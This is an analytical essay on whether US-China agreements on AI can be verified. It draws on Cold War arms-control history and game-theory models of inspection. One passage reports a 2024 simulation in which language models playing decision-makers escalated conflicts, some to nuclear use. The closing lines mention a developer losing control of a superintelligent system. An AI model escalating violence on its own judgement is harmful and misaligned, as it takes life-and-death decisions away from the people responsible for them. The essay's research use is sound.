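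Anthropic also made a potentially more important commitment to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. The group estimated that following this rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These figures measure the benefit to the world, but Kydd's test concerns the cost to Anthropic. A company can lose sales when its next model arrives late, even if AI as a whole advances almost as fast. Amodei also said that Anthropic was holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, a policy that threatens its revenue more directly. The announcement therefore gives American competitors and regulators some evidence of sincerity. The evidence is limited because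 a company that mainly wanted a reputation for caution, or favourable legislation, might also accept a six-week delay while its research continued.

Anthropic's record is mixed in the same way. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure may explain some of its choices. After Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made a similar commitment, much as Osgood would have hoped. But neither company has given evaluators quite the access that employees have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

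The delay is much weaker as a signal to Beijing. It slowed Anthropic, while OpenAI, Google and other American developers were free to carry on. Two to three days is less than 2 per cent of a six-month American lead, so a US government that wanted only to stay ahead of China would hardly have minded. The essay that announced the delay also endorsed further restrictions on chips.

Lifland and colleagues favour a far stronger signal. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. A government bent on dominance would be reluctant to pause for several months, because doing so would use up much of the American lead. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways to slow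 China down. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

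## What a promise is worth when nobody can check it

By December 2026 the United States and China had given each other several assurances about AI, and neither had accepted inspections. Critics who raise the verification objection consider such assurances worthless. Many are, but an unchecked promise can be useful if neither side would gain by breaking it, or if a breach would be obvious.

### Why cheats make promises too

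Suppose American officials think China is 40 per cent likely to keep a limit on AI research, and Chinese leaders then promise to keep it. Leaders give up nothing by making a promise that nobody can check, so those who meant to cheat would make it as readily as those who meant to comply, and the officials' estimate should stay at 40 per cent. The officials would have learned more from a refusal, since leaders who turn down even such a promise probably object to the limit itself.

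The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises are not necessarily more believable in a trust dilemma, where each side wants restraint if the other is restrained. With the payoffs in the earlier table, a state that has decided to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. It therefore wants the rival to hold back, and will promise restraint whatever it plans to do. But the economist Gary Charness found in 2000 that players of such games in the laboratory cooperated more when one of them could first announce what they intended to do, though they had only a little money at stake.

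A promise can also help by settling what counts as restraint, so that two governments that want to cooperate know what to do. It can do this even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the government that makes it.

### What stands in the way of checking

Some promises cannot be verified, even in principle. If a president promises never to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, inspectors can examine today's equipment and procedures, but not what a future president will decide.

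Other promises cannot be verified with present tools. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played military or foreign policy decision-makers in a simulation. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why testing is difficult, since an inspector could run a model many times and still miss something it does rarely. Better tools may help, as they did under the INF Treaty, when experts used a neutron detector to tell banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside.

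A promise may also go unverified even though the parties know how to verify it. American and Russian inspectors used to count warheads on each other's missiles under New START. Their visits stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. If the two governments now promised to respect its old limits, each would have to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

The remedy depends on why a promise can't be checked. Diplomats can negotiate inspections and engineers can develop better tools, but neither inspections nor tools can verify a promise about future intentions. The parties would do better to promise something observable, such as keeping certain equipment out of a command post.

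### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, also promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The treaty created no body to inspect them. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

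The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own programme. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, which was supposedly a civilian organisation making medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Biopreparat and the Soviet military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

The first strong public evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow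 strip downwind of the site.

Insiders revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that the Soviet Union was cheating or show Soviet officials that it was itself complying.

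In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to help check compliance. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a complete text, under which states would declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits and submit to investigations if another member accused them. The United States rejected it that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. In December a review conference broke off after the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty still has no inspection system.

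Inspections would also have been difficult because the treaty distinguishes forbidden from permitted work largely by its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials called this defensive research into what an enemy could do. An inspector could have confirmed every physical detail of these projects and still been unsure whether they broke the treaty.

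### How far the comparison with AI holds

Fujimoto and Benz favour arms control for military AI, but they present the Biological Weapons Convention as a serious argument against their own position. They blame its lack of inspections on three features of biological research that AI shares: private companies do it as well as governments, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of the technology is dual-use. They expect AI to be even harder to check because software is intangible and changes quickly, its supply chains are complex, and inspectors would struggle to separate military uses from civilian ones.

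The comparison with biological weapons is strongest for promises about how governments use AI, because an army can use the same model to plan food deliveries or to select targets, much as a laboratory can grow the same bacterium for a vaccine or a bomb. It is weaker for promises about training frontier models, which takes very large numbers of specialised chips that few companies have. But even large facilities can be hard to check. Biopreparat was enormous, yet satellite photographs could not show what was going on inside its buildings, and they cannot show what is going on inside a data centre either.

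The incentives also differ. Nixon gave up weapons his advisers thought the country could do without, whereas governments would be strongly tempted to cheat on a limit on frontier AI.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that the features of biology made formal verification politically impossible. But politics in Washington also mattered, since many other governments were willing to keep working from the 2001 text when the United States rejected it. The United States replied that an inspection system can be acceptable to most governments and still fail to catch cheats.

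### Agreements that need little checking

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. Each wanted to be able to explain itself in an emergency, so neither had much to gain by cutting the line. If one side had stopped answering, the other would have noticed at the next test message.

A message sent over a hotline may be false, so a hotline is most useful when the receiver can compare the message with other evidence. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid and were not joining the war. Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet, so Soviet leaders did not have to rely on his word alone.

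The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 went further and restricted what the American and Soviet navies could do. Their warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The governments agreed that their ships would keep a safe distance and would not simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns at passing vessels. Naval officers would meet every year to discuss complaints. The navies could detect violations without inspectors, because the crew of the endangered ship could see and photograph them. Serious incidents became less common but did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

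American and Chinese officers hold similar talks today. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials met in Washington in November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. Progress can be slow even on these subjects. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. They were still working on it in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

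Cheating on a limit to the pace of AI research could bring a large advantage and go undetected, unlike breaking these agreements. Cold War negotiators eased a similar problem by limiting weapons that satellites could count.

### Norms at home and false comfort

A promise can also affect what a government does by giving its own officials, judges and voters grounds to object. Much of the evidence comes from human rights treaties, which usually involve little inspection. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons found that the treaties improved conduct most where citizens had both a reason to use them and some freedom to do so, mainly in countries between stable democracy and firm dictatorship. However, in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that countries that ratified often behaved no better than others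 and sometimes worse. She suggested that ratification might relieve the pressure on them to change.

The Biological Weapons Convention partly supports both views. It requires members to outlaw biological weapons at home, and governments no longer defend such weapons openly. But Soviet citizens did not know about their country's programme, so they could not use the treaty to oppose it.

A promise about military AI that nobody can check could constrain the United States more than China. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in military uses of AI, although Congress has not passed them. If it did, American legislators, courts and journalists could press the Pentagon to comply. Chinese officials who made the same promise would face much less public scrutiny. Such a promise can therefore strengthen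 the exploitation objection even if it improves American behaviour.

Weak promises can give false comfort. Legislators might drop a stricter bill, for instance, because they think a promise between two presidents has dealt with the danger. People who know how little such a promise guarantees are less likely to make this mistake.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The two governments have made four main promises about AI. The last row of the table follows the American account, which China has not confirmed in writing.

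| Promise | What would break it or defeat its purpose | Who could see this |
|---|---|---|
| Humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Giving a machine the power to order a launch by itself | Insiders and perhaps spies; others might learn only after a launch |
| The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Cancelling meetings, or sending officials who cannot discuss the subject | Both governments, at once |
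| They will set up a channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Failing to set it up, not answering, or hiding an incident | The other government would notice silence on the line, but might never learn of a hidden incident |
| Humans will take part in major military decisions (November 2026) | Letting an AI system begin a major operation by itself | Mainly people in the chain of command |

#### Human control of nuclear weapons

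In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") reports. The promise required little of the United States, which had already adopted this policy in 2022.

Neither government has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might even insist that their adversaries keep humans in control. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a warning in September 1983 that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds.

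Still, a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter in the 1980s, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. By most accounts, Perimeter left the final step to officers in a bunker, so it is unclear whether the system would have broken a promise like the one made in 2024.

#### The dialogue and the incident channel

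China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks on AI shortly before the September summit in Washington. At the summit, Trump and Xi set up a formal dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the agreement in much the same terms, so the two governments at least appear to agree on what they promised.

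The United States and China can each attend every meeting on AI and still achieve very little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the Geneva talks in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two countries' leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further steps.

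The incident channel may not be working yet. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* ("MI6 proposes an AI hotline with China") reported in early December that neither government had said whether it was in operation. Once it is, silence will be hard to interpret. If American AI agents attack Chinese computers and Beijing receives no warning, the US government may be hiding the incident, or it may not know about it because AI companies aren't required to report it.

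The channel should be more useful when both sides can already see that something has gone wrong. Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called on 5 December for crisis hotlines between the West and China. If an AI failure disrupted essential services in several countries, a government might mistake it for an attack, and an early explanation could prevent retaliation. But the explanation may not be convincing. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI failures are often hard to explain, so a government may be unable to show that an incident was accidental or guarantee that it will not happen again.

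#### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that no major operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent used the term "SI" ("super intelligence"), the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

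VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz notes that China's Foreign Ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems.

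Bessent's phrases would also have different effects. A rule about "any" military decision could require a person to approve each target a drone selects. A rule about launching "major" operations might require only that a general approve a campaign, and machines could then choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide what counts as major and how much human involvement is enough. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

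Armies have reasons to minimize the human role. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. An officer who approves every recommendation without time to examine it would satisfy many versions of the promise, and even a colleague in the same room might not notice that the machine was effectively deciding. The United States is also expanding its use of such systems. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

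#### No commitment to slow down

Bessent had set out American aims for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the channel for serious incidents. His aims did not include a limit on training or a commitment to slow development.

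Breaking any of these promises would do little to help either country develop frontier AI faster. This helps explain why both governments could make them without inspections, and why Sacks's complaint that nobody can check on China is a much weaker objection to these promises than to a slowdown.

Bessent treated the promises as separate from the competition with China. After the Shenzhen summit he said, "We must stay ahead", and argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

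## How much checking an agreement needs, and why states refuse it

If a state could gain a lot by breaking an agreement, its rival needs some way to check compliance. American negotiators came to treat verification as a matter of degree, though Sacks's complaint that "we can't verify" makes it sound all or nothing. The negotiators wanted what they called effective verification, which may miss some cheating but must detect any violation that matters militarily in time to respond.

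### Effective verification

Paul Nitze, who headed the American delegation when talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981, gave the best-known definition of adequate verification at the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. If the Soviet Union broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to find out early enough to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister, 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). A state that expects to lose the benefit also has less reason to cheat.

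In a December 1987 speech, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only a right to inspect any place at any time offered hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right. But a hidden missile would be of little military use unless the Soviet Union tested it, trained troops to fire it and maintained bases for it, and American intelligence could detect all of those activities.

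One weakness of the standard is that a state might cheat in many small ways, none significant alone. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker therefore added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations. Another weakness is that people disagree about what is significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often mattered militarily and that monitoring had not deterred them, citing the SS-25 missile and a missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agreed that the radar was a clear violation but thought it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

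The INF Treaty had a mixed compliance record. Hafemeister describes six Soviet violations as mostly sloppiness, such as parking missiles just outside the sites where crews were to destroy them. A seventh case was more serious. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a type covered by the treaty, and the United States learned that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to three allies. The American government concluded that Soviet negotiators had acted in bad faith. Still, 72 missiles equal only about 4 per cent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed.

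### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

A simpler way to meet the standard is to limit only what a rival can see. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ended up doing this in 1963, after almost five years of trying to ban all nuclear tests.

The difficulty was underground testing, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a 1958 conference of experts that proposed 170 monitoring posts. The experts thought these could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT), but only 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Kennedy therefore insisted on a limited number of visits to the sites of suspicious tremors (*Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, 1962).

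American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. They later came down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He suspected that the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963, according to the Arms Control Association, he withdrew his offer of inspections but also stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban.

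The treaty the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as the fallout stayed inside the country. In *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) explained that it prohibited only tests "that we ourselves can police". He accepted that an illegal test might escape detection, but argued that no such test could teach the Soviet Union enough to overcome American nuclear forces. He also thought the risk of cheating was much smaller than the risk of unlimited testing.

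The three governments made the treaty easy to verify by leaving out much of what they had wanted to stop. Underground tests became routine, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to keep developing nuclear weapons. Its clearest success was in public health, because it ended the superpowers' open-air tests.

### How much detection is enough

Many people explain the rarity of arms control by saying that rivals could cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state that means to comply can prove it by letting its rival look. They use a game-theory model to work out why it might refuse. In the basic version, only one state can arm and only the other monitors. Each period of the game has the same steps:

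1. The monitoring state offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. Alternatively, it takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, which ends the game.
2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret. This has a cost and may fail.
4. If the arming succeeds, everyone finds out at once. If it fails, the monitoring state may or may not detect the attempt.

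Under a *closed deal*, the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence, while under an *open deal* the arming state also helps, for instance by admitting inspectors. Either way, the monitoring state offers generous terms as long as the arming state seems to comply, and withdraws them if it discovers cheating.

Coe and Vaynman's condition for a closed deal uses these quantities:

- **δ** is the weight on the next period, as in the earlier example of repeated cheating.
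- **λ** (lambda) is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period.
- **τ** (tau) is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has failed.
- **k** is the cost of the attempt.
- **W** is what the arming state can expect once it has new weapons, and **V** is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then.
- **S** is the surplus, meaning everything that the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the largest reward that the monitoring state can afford to offer.

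A closed deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The left-hand side is what a state can expect to lose by cheating. It forfeits the reward if its arming succeeds, because the new weapons become known, or if its arming fails and its rival notices the attempt. The right-hand side is its expected gain, which is the improvement from V to W times the chance of success, minus the cost of trying.

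Suppose δ is 0.95, k is 0.05, S is 1 and W − V is 3. If λ is 0.1, the right-hand side is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.235. The left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.235 when τ is about 0.16. The monitoring state therefore needs at least a 16 per cent chance of detecting each failed attempt. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Detection needed in each period |
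|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Secret arming is twice as likely to succeed (λ = 0.2) | About 43% |
| Success is worth twice as much (W − V = 6) | About 50% |
| The deal saves half as much (S = 0.5) | About 44% |

The 16 per cent chance of detection applies in every period, so if a state kept trying to arm, its rival would have about a 60 per cent chance of catching it before it succeeded.

The numbers are invented, and in a real dispute they would not vary separately, since a state that can arm faster also has better prospects without a deal. But the formula explains why some limits need closer watching than others. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a complete ban, because a few secret weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred. They also expect warships to be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons, because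 warships are large physical objects that look different from civilian ones.

### When inspectors learn too much

If a state's own intelligence isn't good enough, inspections can fill the gap. But inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn where a country is weak. For example, checking a military base for banned weapons can also show an inspector how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

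An open deal must therefore also limit how much the monitoring state gains from what the inspectors learn. If it gains too much, that state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Khrushchev saw this kind of risk in inspections, which he worried would reveal Soviet weakness.

Extending the example above shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 20. Without a deal, the two states fight, which leaves the monitoring state with 17 and the arming state with 2 and destroys the remaining 1. The arming state would have 5 if it managed to arm first. Under an open deal, it could always expel the inspectors and start arming, an option worth about 2.25 to it when λ is 0.1. It will not accept less than that, which leaves at most 17.75 for the monitoring state.

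If inspections raised the monitoring state's prospects in a war from 17 to 18, it would do better by attacking, and no division of the 20 would satisfy both sides. If they raised its prospects only to 17.5, at the other's expense, a deal might still be possible. But the monitoring state would then insist on at least 17.5. That would leave less to reward compliance, so the chance of detection would have to rise from 16 per cent to about 22 per cent. When inspectors cannot reach the necessary level of detection without learning too much, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to a war.

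Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They assume that a state can arm only a little in each period before its rival can react.

The trade-off is more severe when the activity to be checked could take place at sensitive sites. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large and few, and many are civilian. Work on turning that material into a bomb is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. It could happen at any of a country's military bases, so inspectors would have to visit many more sensitive places to rule it out. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases.

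### Evidence from past negotiations

#### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War, the United States demanded that Iraq prove it had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it obstructed United Nations inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

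Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life. The United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had placed agents in inspection teams. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but an inspector who searched them would also learn how he was guarded. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

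American intelligence could not settle the question from outside. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence for Saddam's motive, but they do not establish this conclusion, because an American government that wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons might have invaded even if inspectors had found nothing.

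#### The great powers between the world wars

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

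Inspections could have helped, since the Allies had successfully supervised German disarmament after the First World War. Britain resisted them because its military stocks had run dangerously low, and one minister did not want outsiders to see the "bareness of the cupboard". Part of the danger was that France, an ally, might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. In the model, the harm comes from an inspector who turns on the state it inspects, so this case fits the general idea that revealing a secret can be harmful better than it fits the model's mathematics.

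#### Intermediate-range missiles

Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles covered by the INF talks travelled on trucks and could move at night. American officials therefore proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the negotiations that broke down in 1983. Soviet officials refused because they believed the Americans wanted to study other Soviet weapons.

In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman describe how American officials turned against their own proposal for on-site inspections when they realised that Soviet inspectors could demand to see stealth technology, radar and even factories that had nothing to do with missiles. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let inspectors into a plant that made breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

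When the talks resumed in 1985, both sides looked for something safer. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage was identical to the banned SS-20's. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage of each departing missile inside its closed canister. The scan could identify an SS-20 while revealing little about an SS-25.

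Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the general staff warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. His political colleagues overruled him, having decided that the armed forces wanted to avoid embarrassment more than to protect vital secrets. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was more than the Americans would accept.

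This case is the clearest evidence that better-designed inspections can help, but the change in Soviet thinking has two possible explanations. Gorbachev may have accepted a treaty because he had come to see inspections as harmless, or he may have wanted a treaty for other reasons and so been more willing to believe inspections were harmless.

#### The Freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in American factories. Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which limited some of the same weapons without on-site inspections.

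Coe and Vaynman argue that Moscow accepted SALT I after refusing the Freeze because better satellites let each side count the other's missile silos and submarines. They note that negotiators also changed the limits from missiles, which the Freeze would have covered, to launchers, because satellites could see a silo more reliably than the missile inside it. In a footnote, they add that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. That could have been reason enough for Moscow to refuse, with or without inspections.

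### What these cases can prove

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. This shows that they chose important cases, but much of that money would have been spent even without the fear of inspections, because no treaty was ever going to cover everything that the superpowers bought.

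The archives show that officials in several countries and periods took the trade-off seriously. As early as 1951, the CIA warned in an estimate that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. The archives cannot show that the two sides would have reached agreement if inspections had been safe, because a government that doesn't want a treaty has good reason to say that inspections would endanger its security. Domestic politics is a rival explanation. Coe and Vaynman respond that hawks and doves quarrelled over verification mainly because of the trade-off, since doves could have given hawks as many inspections as they wanted if inspections had been harmless. But some hawks, like those Trachtenberg speaks for today, objected to the limits themselves.

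### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* how the technology affects the trade-off. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some and not others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two variables.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. When the two uses look alike, a state needs closer monitoring to detect cheating. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who examines it is likely to learn about much else.

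Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time. The table shows what they expected in each category, with examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Agreements with few or no inspections: warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases) |
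| **Hard to tell apart** | Narrow agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology, chemical weapons (6 cases) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 (5 cases) |

Nuclear technology shows how a state can accept close inspection. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so outsiders cannot judge its purpose from a distance. But nuclear facilities are mostly separate from other military activity, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk.

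Arms control in space became harder as the technology developed. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites had become important to ordinary military operations and to business. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal so much that they would "create an unacceptable risk".

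Vaynman and Volpe also give a different explanation of SALT I. American satellites had found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for spaceflight and for nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s its nuclear missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. On their account, this change made verification easier more than better cameras did. The two explanations are compatible, because seeing a silo by satellite helps to count missiles only if silos are used for weapons and not for spaceflight.

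The pattern across the 29 cases is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves, and a prediction of "modest" prospects fits both success and failure. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it falls in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because nobody can verify it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that states rarely reach verified agreements on such technologies, but not the claim that they never agree.

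### What follows for AI

Vaynman and Volpe end by placing AI in their theory's dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell the difference. Because armies and companies will use AI for so many things, that access could expose many other secrets. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

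They advise regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what states possess. A state can often see the effects of a rival's actions without inspecting anything. They acknowledge that the state could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response is tolerable for a minor cyberattack, but much less so if a developer loses control of a superintelligent system.

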